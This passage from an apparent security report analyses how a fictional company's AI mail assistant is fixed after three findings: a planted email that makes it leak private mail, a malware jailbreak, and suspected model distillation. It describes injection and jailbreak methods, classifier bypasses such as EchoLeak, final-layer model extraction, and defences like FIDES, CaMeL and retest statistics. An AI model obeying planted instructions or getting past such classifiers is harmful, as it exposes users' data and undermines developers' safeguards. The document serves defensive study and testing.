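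| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses far less compute than the older one, but the evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker because it rests on one jailbreak. At the older system's rate, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the original version, but the older system's rate in their own tests was only 0.073%.

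No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of work. But experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. A classifier can still reduce the harm when an attacker gets past it, because disguising a request often makes the answer worse. On a test of difficult science questions, one disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%.

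Nasr and colleagues didn't test Anthropic's system, so their results don't contradict these. Three of the four classifiers they broke were small models that judge text largely out of context, and their automated attacker had access to the classifiers' scores. Anthropic's final system uses a much larger classifier and covers a narrow set of subjects. A company can't assume that a classifier it buys or builds will perform like Anthropic's. A company that rents its model usually can't add a probe, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

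Classifiers have had less success against injection. In the hardest coding test of Claude Fable 5.1, described earlier, they greatly reduced the share of successful attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

### Permissions, exits and approval

Marking, training and classifiers are all meant to stop an attack from changing the model's behaviour. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that if defences in the prompt or the model fail, they cannot control what happens next. Other fixes limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

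The simplest fix is to give the agent fewer tools and less data. OWASP recommends reducing the number of tools, what each one can do, and what permissions it has. Microsoft lets companies label sensitive files so that Copilot can't summarise them. These restrictions work however someone words an attack, but they don't prevent misuse of whatever access remains. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a planted instruction can make an agent with permission to send email leak private data in a message that looks ordinary.

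Engineers can also block the routes by which data leaves. An assistant that displays an image from an outside server has to contact that server, and the request can carry data. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak of this kind, Microsoft blocked that route and then looked for similar ones, such as untrusted links. Data can still leak if engineers miss one route. Reddy and Gujral describe how EchoLeak got past both an injection classifier and a link filter. Letting an assistant contact only a short list of approved destinations is therefore safer than trying to list every destination to block.

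Human approval suits actions that users sometimes want and attackers can abuse. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to send it. But people stop reading approval requests they see all day. The mail assistant's library entry for F1 requires confirmation whenever outside content has entered the model's input. Because the assistant's job is to read email, users would have to confirm almost every message it sends.

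Approval is still necessary when the right action depends on what the user wants. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads online instructions to install a package. The package may be useful or malicious, and even a perfect model might be unable to determine whether the user would accept the risk.

### Keeping untrusted text from steering actions

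A more ambitious fix lets an agent read untrusted text but prevents that text from determining what the agent does. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a design from Microsoft. FIDES labels each piece of data with how trustworthy its source is and who may read it. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy, so the decision to allow the action doesn't depend on the model.

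When a model combines two pieces of data, the result may go only to people who were allowed to read both. In F1, the stranger and the user may read the planted email, while a colleague and the user may read the private message. Only the user may read both, so the sending tool would refuse to send the stranger anything the model wrote after reading the two messages, whatever the planted email told the model to do.

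FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check recent emails for a meeting request and add it to the calendar. The main model sees placeholders instead of the emails. A separate model with no tools reads the emails and answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the date, time and participants in a fixed format, and the main model passes them to the calendar tool without seeing them. A planted email could cause a false or incorrect calendar entry, but it couldn't make the assistant forward the user's mail.

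Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The injection counts below exclude cases the benchmark misjudged, and the last four columns show the tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
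| FIDES, without policy checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The paper emphasises that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks, but most companies will compare it with the agent they already have. Averaged over the four areas, the ordinary agent without checks completed 84% of tasks and FIDES with checks completed 50%. Fewer tasks are lost with a better model. With OpenAI's o1, for example, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so current models would probably do better still.

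The zero also depends on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. That is a reasonable way to test the checks, but a real company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it labels calendar invitations as trusted, an attacker can plant instructions there, and the checks will let them through.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is stricter. A model writes a complete plan from the user's request before it sees any outside data. A special interpreter then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks it before each tool call. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections it was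 built to stop succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

That loss may not stay small on tasks that require an agent to change its plan or policy along the way. Xiang and colleagues note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this, so the benchmark rarely penalises a fixed plan. The tasks in a newer benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026), do require it. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that no attacks on CaMeL succeeded in AgentDyn, but CaMeL also completed no tasks, with every model tested. This result may exaggerate the problem, because CaMeL needs extensive rules written for each set of tasks, and better rules might have helped.

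Progent keeps the ordinary agent and adds rules that limit which tools it may call and with what inputs. A language model writes the rules and can change them during a task. Xiang and colleagues consider this a weakness because the model reads outside text when it updates the rules, so a planted email might cause it to loosen them.

Narisetty and colleagues tested that possibility on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack aimed at the rule-writing model succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but the researchers think their attack may have been weak. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools of this kind, although they are open about the study's limits.

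With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack in this test fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent made about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Some of the drop in successful attacks may have come from the agent doing less of everything. In the Slack tasks, successful attacks fell from 58% to 11%, but completed tasks also fell from 48% to 21%. The banking results are more convincing because successful attacks fell from 19% to 2% while the agent completed as many tasks as before.

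### Containing the model or hardening it

OWASP's 2026 guidance, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, tells designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary. Designers should therefore limit what the model can do and where its output can go. Microsoft's developer guidance also treats indirect injection as inevitable.

Developers of leading models can reply that hardening has improved. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agentic safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting injection, including in the browser tests where no attack succeeded. These gains benefit every user without removing features or asking users for approval, whereas a design like FIDES can make an agent noticeably less useful every day to prevent an attack that most users may never face.

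The strongest reason for containment is that even an attack that rarely works can cause many leaks when it is repeated at scale. If a planted email works once in 1,000 tries, an attacker who sends it to 100,000 mailboxes can expect about 100 leaks, and sending more costs almost nothing. An attacker that combined known techniques succeeded about 1% of the time against Anthropic's browser extension, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even that rate as a meaningful risk. Opus 5 did better, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, but that is too few scenarios to rule out a success rate of one in 1,000.

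A company can use containment for some actions and hardening for others within the same product. Containment is justified for actions that could do serious or irreversible harm, such as sending private mail to a stranger. Hardening is more suitable where mistakes are easy to reverse, or where strict rules would prevent the agent from doing its job. The two also support each other. Xiang and colleagues suggest using models for security decisions that fixed rules can't handle, but showing them only short, structured information. It is easier to train a model to judge whether a proposed change of plan is suspicious than to make it resist injected instructions in every possible email.

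#### Why jailbreaks are harder to contain

Containment works well against injection because the attacker usually needs the assistant to do something the user didn't ask for. Code can check the recipient of an email or the source of its contents without understanding the text. In a jailbreak, the user asks for the harmful content and receives it in the reply. The company can only block the reply itself, so it again needs a classifier to judge whether each reply is harmful.

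Both jailbreaks and injections have exceptions. If a user jailbreaks an agent to misuse its tools, narrower permissions will help. Some injections change only what the assistant writes, for example by putting the wrong amount in an invoice summary. Narisetty and colleagues point out that controls on actions don't prevent this, and CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude it from their goals.

#### When the deployment drives the score

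When an agent's autonomy, tools or memory contribute much more to the AIVSS score than the flaw does, OWASP advises limiting those features first. These limits also reduce the risk from the next flaw in the same agent, which a patch for one flaw can't do.

F1 doesn't meet this condition, since the flaw itself contributes 7.0 of its 8.7 points. Restricting the sending tool is still the right place to start, because the attack can't send the message without it. So the advice is more useful as a question for engineers (would this flaw matter if the agent could do less?) than as a rule that depends on the exact numbers.

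### Fixing F1, the planted email

As an interim mitigation, the company switches off the assistant's ability to send mail. This takes hours, and an attacker can't get around it by rewording the planted email. Engineers should remove the permission on the mail server instead of telling the model not to send anything, because a model that is following an attacker's instructions may ignore that command. OWASP warns against shutdown controls that depend on an agent obeying a command.

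Two smaller changes block other routes of attack. The assistant stops displaying remote images and links in its summaries. It also drafts each reply using only the current conversation, because a user might send a draft without noticing that it contains text from another message. Users lose automatic sending and some helpful context, but they can still read summaries and send drafts themselves.

In the fictitious timeline, the engineers' first attempt at a lasting fix was a classifier for planted instructions, and a variant of the attack got past it. Their second attempt changes how the assistant works:

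- **Automatic summaries:** a separate call to the model reads one new message at a time, with no tools and no access to the rest of the mailbox.
- **Sending:** the assistant may send a message without asking only if every recipient was already allowed to read everything the model read while writing it.
- **Exceptions:** otherwise, the user sees the recipients and the full text, including any passages from other conversations, and decides whether to send it.

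The first change removes the conditions for F1 with little loss of function, since summarising a message rarely requires the whole mailbox. However, the assistant can no longer mention that a new message answers a question from last week. The rule for sending is based on the central idea of FIDES but is much simpler to build, because each email already lists its recipients. The rule also limits approval requests to unusual cases, so users are more likely to read them.

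A stranger could still make a summary misleading. Marking and training can make this less common, and linking each summary to the original message lets the user check it. The company should treat misleading summaries as a separate finding with its own severity.

### Fixing F2, the jailbreak

The successful replies in F2 concerned malware, and there is no tool to switch off. Limiting the mail assistant to email tasks would help inside the product, but customers can also query the model directly.

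A classifier that checks each question and answer together is the best interim mitigation. Engineers can deploy one within the 30 days allowed for containment, and it can cover both the assistant and direct queries. Blocking the wording of the known jailbreak would be quicker, but an attacker could get around it by changing a few words. Wrongful refusals will mainly affect customers who work in security, because an email about a malware outbreak may look like a request for malware. The team should therefore measure refusals on such emails before choosing how strict to make the classifier.

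The company also has to combine the classifier with account limits. If the classifier catches 90% of harmful replies, the jailbreak's success rate falls from 6% to 0.6%, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 45% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. If the company suspends the account after the third blocked reply, that chance is at most 27% (1 − 0.9³), however many times the attacker tries.

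Automatic suspension would punish innocent customers. A typical customer sends about 6,000 queries in 19 days. Even at a very good false-alarm rate of 0.05%, about three of that customer's replies would be blocked by mistake. A person should therefore review an account after three blocked replies, perhaps with a temporary limit if all three came within an hour.

For the lasting fix, the company trains the model on many versions of the technique, across several subjects, and keeps the classifier. Training can fit within the 120-day target and should reduce the number of harmful replies the classifier has to catch. It also gives some protection if the classifier fails. The training data should include plenty of legitimate questions about malware so that the model doesn't become too cautious.

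The company doesn't have to start this work immediately. If wider testing shows that F2 gives attackers nothing beyond public information, the company could reasonably keep the classifier as the lasting fix and save retraining for a more serious jailbreak. If F2 gives experts new help, the company should block the affected subjects for most customers at once and start training without waiting for the original deadline.

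## Limiting model extraction

After repairing a jailbreak or an injection, engineers can test the same attack again, but model extraction usually has no single failing input to repair. In F3, the suspected attempt to copy the mail assistant's model, the company would have answered any one of the 410,000 queries for another customer. The harm comes from the queries taken together, so the company has to judge patterns of use over days or weeks.

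Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that looks ordinary on its own. It asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which many honest customers might want. Anthropic treats the prompt as part of an attack when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

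### Copying weights and copying behaviour

Someone who wants to copy a model can try to recover its exact parameters, or collect its answers and train another model to imitate them. Training on another model's answers is called *distillation*, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

Distillation is a greater threat to today's large models than the recovery of their exact parameters. Public research has recovered little beyond a model's final layer, while developers report that rivals have collected millions of answers.

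### How Google and OpenAI dealt with a leaking layer

The best-documented case of parameter recovery is also a complete public example of finding, disclosing and fixing an extraction flaw. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the ordinary query interface to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. They also found the layer's width, which OpenAI had kept secret and which is often related to a model's total size.

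| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. The recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones, apart from a mathematical transformation that the method couldn't determine. But the final layer holds only a small share of a large model's parameters, about 0.4% in LLaMA 65B, an open model that the researchers used to check their method.

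The researchers attacked OpenAI's models with its permission and later deleted the data. They never recovered the final layer of the GPT-3.5 models, so the costs for those models are estimates. According to a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers had the idea in 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They built a demonstration in November and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its service after the standard 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers then published.

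The attack depended on an option called logit bias, which lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. The attack was about ten times cheaper when customers could also see the model's probabilities, so Google and OpenAI limited queries that use both features. If the tenfold difference applied to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, recovering its final layer would cost about $20,000 instead of $2,000, which a rival company could still afford. Removing logit bias would have been a stronger fix, but some customers have legitimate uses for it, such as controlling the form of an answer. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so this attack didn't work on its models.

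The researchers saw no immediate practical consequences of learning one layer, and thought a direct extension of their attack could "probably not" recover a whole model. They left open whether attacks like theirs add much to the danger that distillation already poses. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) builds on their work and looks one layer deeper, but still concentrates on the end of the model.

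Google and OpenAI could fix this flaw by restricting a little-used combination of features. Distillation requires only the model's answers, which are what customers pay for, so a developer has no equivalent feature to restrict. The 2024 blog post didn't treat distillation as a pressing problem, because copying a model generally cost no less than training one. Two years later, developers were reporting large distillation campaigns against their models.

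### The accusations of 2026

In February, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had tried to distil their models, and Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies. In June, it accused a fourth, Alibaba, in a letter to two US senators, as Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports. Anthropic's figures are:

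| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 |

DeepSeek, the best known of the first three, accounts for only about 1% of their exchanges.

Anthropic says it identified these three companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, and similar observations by other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. The attribution is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest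 and cites these campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese companies distilling American models. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies took billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They also say the Chinese government probably knew about it.

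The advisory lists the models and skills that the companies allegedly targeted, but some details are inconsistent. For example, it says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The error may be only in the dates, but it is a reason not to treat every entry in the list as established.

#### How China and the companies replied

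China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected similar accusations in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the United States had no evidence and was applying a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models appeared too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them.

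After the advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that this did not address the allegations against individual companies. The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek had previously said it trained its V3 model on web data and had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI.

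#### How much does distillation explain?

The three agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both views appear in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

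The published figures can't settle this because they measure how much text the companies collected, not how much it improved their models. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the collected answers, but only the companies have the data to do that. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, suggested that the copied abilities may not hold up as developers get better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If so, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen again, though that would be hard to interpret because chip restrictions could have the same effect.

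The Reuters review shows that distillation can be useful on a small scale. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and produced 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. A typical customer of the mail assistant receives about 6,000 answers in 19 days, so a company that looks only for very high volumes could miss someone who wants to copy one skill.

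### Distillation and the law

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter defending it as an essential technique and asking policymakers to distinguish it from unauthorised data collection, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). An intellectual property specialist told Caixin that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough for companies to use the definition in court.

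A developer therefore depends heavily on its contract with customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict using their models' output to build competing models. These terms give a developer grounds to close an account, but they are harder to enforce against someone who used a false name or bought access through a reseller in another country. US export controls don't help in these cases. Kevin Wolf, a former US export official, says in Osmonbekov (2026), *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, that querying a model through its interface is not exporting it.

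### What each control can do

| Control | How it helps | Main weakness | Burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Slow down each account | Copiers open more accounts | Heavy users reach the limit |
| Identity checks | Make extra accounts harder to open | Resellers and false identities | Delay and less privacy |
| Detection across accounts | Reveals coordinated use | Copiers mix in unrelated traffic | Pooled records and mistaken links |
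| Less detailed replies | Withhold probabilities or reasoning | The answers alone are useful | Missing features |
| Altered answers | Make the collected data less useful | Copiers check the quality | Worse answers for anyone wrongly suspected |
| Watermarking | May provide evidence of copying | Rewriting or translation | Possible small loss of quality |
| Contract terms and bans | Allow the company to end access | New accounts replace old ones | Wrongful bans |

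In the 2024 case, giving customers less detail led to a measured tenfold increase in cost. Anthropic lists several defences against distillation, including classifiers and tools that look for coordinated accounts, but does not say how many campaigns they catch or how many honest customers they flag.

Withholding detail helps less against distillation because copiers can prompt the model for some of what was withheld. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer, which would give a rival examples of step-by-step reasoning to train on.

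Anthropic focused its identity checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because people most often used these routes to create fraudulent accounts. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it puts extra checks on students and small companies.

Bans are similarly limited. Anthropic found one reseller's network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing accounts as Anthropic banned them. The network mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests, so an overly broad ban could also cut off customers who weren't involved in the copying. The three agencies recommend finding such networks by looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and by comparing records between AI companies and cloud providers. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling customers' queries to find linked accounts can create serious privacy risks.

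The agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected copiers. This could make a campaign less worthwhile without revealing that the developer had noticed it. But according to the advisory, the Chinese companies have sophisticated ways to check the quality of the answers they collect. An honest customer mistaken for a copier may be less likely to notice the change, because they trust the service, and could make decisions based on worse answers.

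A watermark is a slight statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. If a rival trains on enough watermarked text, its model may show the same pattern, which would support a claim of copying. Watermarking doesn't prevent copying, and rewriting the answers could weaken the pattern, as the Shanghai researchers' translation step might have done.

### Why a limit on each account isn't enough

Suppose the company that runs the mail assistant limits each account to 1,000 queries a day, about three times typical use, and a rival wants 400,000 answers. These figures are invented.

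| Accounts | Queries per account per day | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 134 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 100 | 300 | 14 |

The daily query limit slows down a rival with three accounts, but one with 20 accounts can finish extracting the model in less than three weeks. A rival with 100 accounts finishes sooner, although each account sends no more queries than an ordinary customer. Reducing the limit to 300 queries a day would interrupt many honest customers, while the rival would need only 67 accounts to finish in 20 days.

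A shared limit for linked accounts works better, but most of the benefit comes from finding nearly all the accounts. If the company discovers that all 20 accounts belong to the same customer and gives them a single allowance of 1,000 queries a day, collecting the answers takes 400 days. If it links only ten of them, the other ten keep their own allowances and the rival needs 37 days.

Anthropic's reports suggest that attackers can realistically spread model extraction across enough accounts to stay under per-account limits. The alleged Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or about 26 a day. Some accounts may have sent far more than others, but a daily limit low enough to stop the average account would make the service useless for many customers.

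### What counts as fixing F3

The company can't make copying impossible while it sells answers, so it needs a different definition of "fixed" for F3. It could close the finding when a similar campaign would cost a copier much more, or when analysts would detect the campaign before it produced a useful copy. Either target needs a number; for example, the company might require its systems to flag linked accounts before those accounts have collected 20,000 answers, instead of after 410,000.

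The team can choose that number by training small models on increasing amounts of the assistant's output and seeing when they become useful. If a few thousand answers are enough to copy a valuable skill, analysts can't tell copiers from ordinary customers by query volume. They would then have to rely more on the content of the queries, such as F3's many short questions on subjects unrelated to email.

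F3 is still only a suspicion, so the immediate response should be easy to reverse. Within the seven days allowed for containment, the company can put the three linked accounts under one limit and ask the customer what the queries are for. It shouldn't secretly alter the answers, because the customer may be running a legitimate evaluation and would get false results. The accounts already receive only text replies, so there is little extra detail to withhold.

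If the company confirms the copying, it can ban the accounts and enforce its contract. To make future copying harder, it can apply shared limits to all linked accounts and require identity checks before anyone sends large numbers of direct queries to the model. Customers who use only the mail assistant wouldn't need to do anything. The customer responsible for the copying would still have the answers it had already collected.

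## Retesting before a fix is accepted

Testers need more than a rerun of the original attack to decide whether a finding can be closed, because the attack can stop working while the weakness remains. This happened with PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents, after its developers patched a flaw that let an attacker's code load as a tool. Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, replayed the original attack on version 4.6.31 and it failed, but code of the same kind still loaded by a second route. The developers closed that route in version 4.6.32, and it has its own CVE record, which calls it a bypass of the first patch.

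A retest should therefore confirm seven things, in this order:

1. **Original attack:** it fails on the version and configuration that will ship.
2. **Variants:** reworded attacks fail, and so do attacks planted in other places.
3. **Informed tester:** someone who didn't build the fix, but knows how it works, can't get around it within a stated budget.
4. **Harmful effect:** the application blocks it even if an attack fools the model.
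5. **Ordinary tasks:** they still work, and the system refuses no more legitimate requests than before.
6. **Older findings:** none has returned.
7. **Monitoring:** it would reveal a recurrence.

The first two checks are cheap, so a fix that fails either can go back to the engineers before anyone spends days attacking it. The mail assistant's findings need different versions of each check:

| Check | F1: planted email | F2: jailbreak | F3: suspected copying |
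|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | Run LIB-014's test cases | Repeat the known wordings | Replay November's logs and see how soon the system links the accounts |
| Variants | Other wordings, files and invitations | Other wordings and subjects | More accounts, slower queries, mixed traffic |
| Informed tester | Knows the rule for sending mail | Knows how the classifier works | Knows how the company links accounts |
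| Harmful effect | Order the sending tool directly to leak the decoy | Give the classifier harmful replies written in advance | Train a small model on the answers collected before detection |
| Ordinary tasks | Replies and summaries still work | Security staff can still discuss malware | Honest heavy users keep their access |
| Older findings | Full regression suite | Full regression suite | Full regression suite |
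| Monitoring | Alert when the tool blocks a message | Alert after three blocked replies | Alert before linked accounts reach 20,000 answers |

F3 has no failing input to replay, so its checks test the company's controls on copying. These checks are worth running even if this customer turns out to be innocent.

### Testing the version that will ship

A retest should run in a setup that matches production, as the OWASP AI Exchange advises for all tests. Running the test is more reliable than trusting published version numbers. The records for PraisonAI's first flaw listed 4.5.139 as the fixed release, but Garware found that the protection first appeared in 4.5.140. Judging by outside databases, every release of CrewAI, another agent framework, after 1.10.2rc1 was safe, but version 1.11.0 still let an attacker write files outside the permitted folder.

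Interim mitigations can also spoil a retest. If testers leave mail sending turned off, the planted email can't cause a leak by mail, even if the new fix doesn't work. They need a test system with sending turned back on, as it will be after release.

A failed attack can also mean that the test is broken. Garware guards against this with a *positive control*, a permitted action that must succeed in the same run. If the control fails, the result is "inconclusive". If the control succeeds and the attack has no effect, the result is "no violation observed", which covers only the attack, version and configuration tested. As the control for F1, the assistant could send a normal reply to a colleague in each run, and testers could check the log to confirm that the planted text reached the model.

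Garware looked for a second route only in PraisonAI, so the study shows that replaying an attack can miss an open route, but it does not show how often this happens.

### Variants that worked before the fix

In a larger study, *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 41 software flaws that attackers can exploit only through a language model's output or decisions, and asked AI coding agents to repair them. The researchers tested each patch against several variants of the attack and counted it as successful only if it stopped all of them and passed tests of the software's normal functions. On average, the agents repaired 25.8% of the flaws.

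Depending on the agent, between 27% and 44% of failed repairs kept the software working but left at least one attack open. One patch for a chatbot stopped three variants but missed a message that took a different path through the code. The developers' own patch cleaned every message just before display, where all the paths meet. AI agents made the repairs in these results, and some ran on older models, so human engineers may do better, but they can make the same mistake when they work from a single example.

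Ma and colleagues kept a variant only if it worked on the unfixed software and failed after the developers' patch. Testers should also apply the first condition in a retest, by running each variant on the old version first and counting only those that work there. If a reworded email never worked on the old mail assistant, its failure against the new one is not evidence that the fix works. The second condition suits a benchmark with a patch known to be good, but a red team has to keep the variants that still work after the fix.

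### What an informed tester adds

Engineers often know the prepared variants and may have built the fix around them, so the third check needs new attacks written for the repaired system.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, showed that agents that resist known attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones. It tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks against this model, using some of the office tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks the red teamers had held back. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's travel, banking and Slack settings, which they hadn't used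 during development.

A team that reran only the known attacks would have measured 11% instead of 81%. Repeating attacks 25 times, as described earlier, produced a smaller increase, from 57% to 80%, though on different tasks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. The main successor to these tests is the public competition that Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with CAISI and others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates in the competition from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can't be compared directly with the 81%, because they include all the participants' failed drafts, while the 81% was the result for one attack that the red teamers had already perfected.

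For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The participants showed no sign of running out of ideas, so a larger budget would probably have produced more successes. A retest therefore needs a stated budget, so that the result reads "two testers found no leak in 20 hours each" rather than "testers could not break it", which leaves out how hard they tried.

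The organisers planned new scenarios and current models for each later round. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. CAISI reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common. If the mail assistant's model is weaker than the leading ones, testers can save time by starting with attacks that beat those.

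The tester should know how the fix works because a real attacker may find out, and because *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that defences can fail badly against attacks designed for them. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI gives even more help. It tries each draft attack on a simulated copy of the company's browser agent, reads the agent's private reasoning, and revises the attack. The attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

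OpenAI then trains the agent against these attacks. A company that does the same should have a different attacker carry out the retest, since the agent may have learned to resist little beyond the original attacker's usual methods.

### How many clean runs F2 needs

F2's jailbreak succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts before the fix. If it fails in all 50 attempts afterwards, that does not clearly show that the fix worked. Even if the fix did nothing, three successes spread at random over the 100 attempts would all fall in the first 50 about 12% of the time.

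If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can find the highest rate that still gives a clean series at least 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is a one-sided 95% bound, which suits a retest because only the worst plausible rate matters. For 50 clean runs, the bound is 5.8%, almost the same as the 6% measured before the fix.

| Clean runs in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
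|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | More than 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes 299 clean runs. Even then, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts may have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so F2's fix also includes limits on accounts.

A fix that meets the 1% target can still fail this test. If the classifier planned for F2 caught 90% of harmful replies, it would reduce the jailbreak's success rate to 0.6%, but the jailbreak would then have only a 17% chance of failing 299 times in a row. Reliably distinguishing 0.6% from 1% takes thousands of runs, which is practical only with an automated grader.

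The team could instead allow one successful attack in 473 runs, which supports the same conclusion as 299 clean runs. It should choose the rule before testing starts, because a bad fix will eventually pass if testers can keep restarting until they get a clean series.

#### What the arithmetic assumes

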